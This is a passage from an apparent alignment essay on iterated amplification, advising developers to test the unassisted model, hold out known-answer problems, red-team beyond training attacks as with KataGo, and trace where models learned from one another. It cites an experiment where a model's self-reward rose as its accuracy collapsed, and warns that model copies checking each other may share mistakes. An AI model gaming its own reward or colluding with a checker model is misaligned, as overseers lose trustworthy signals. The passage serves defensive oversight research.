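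When a program can check the answers, developers can train on the results and don't need iterated amplification. The comparison with other methods therefore matters mainly for questions a program can't check, where those methods would train on an imperfect substitute for that check, such as user ratings.

### Consequences for practice

Developers who train a model this way should test it without search or other assistance after every round, in addition to testing the amplified system. Search hides the raw policy's mistakes, so the combined system's score wouldn't show that the model had become worse on its own. The answers for this test have to come from outside the training loop. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the model's own reward peaked as its accuracy collapsed, but they note that a small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop. Those problems have to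 stay out of training. Mixing a separate small share of known answers into training at random can help keep the judge accurate, as it did for Rentschler and Roberts.

For important decisions, it makes sense to keep using amplification after training, since search corrects most of the mistakes that distilled engines make in simple endgames. A person who works through the question with several copies of the model also sees the intermediate answers, which distillation discards. If the copies may share a mistake, checking the answer with a different method helps more than consulting them for longer. For instance, a proof checker can reject an argument that every copy accepts.

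Testing also has to go beyond the questions that arise in training, as it did for KataGo. For a question-answering model, specialists would need to write unusual questions, and attackers would need a large share of the computing budget. Developers should keep some kinds of attack out of training, since KataGo's success against familiar attacks did little to predict how it would handle the next one.

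Alignment teams should also record where their training data, judgements and borrowed models came from. A team that uses one language model to check another needs to know whether one learned from the other, as Stockfish did from Leela, or both learned from the same teacher. These records also let the team trace a mistake to its source and find other models that may have inherited it.
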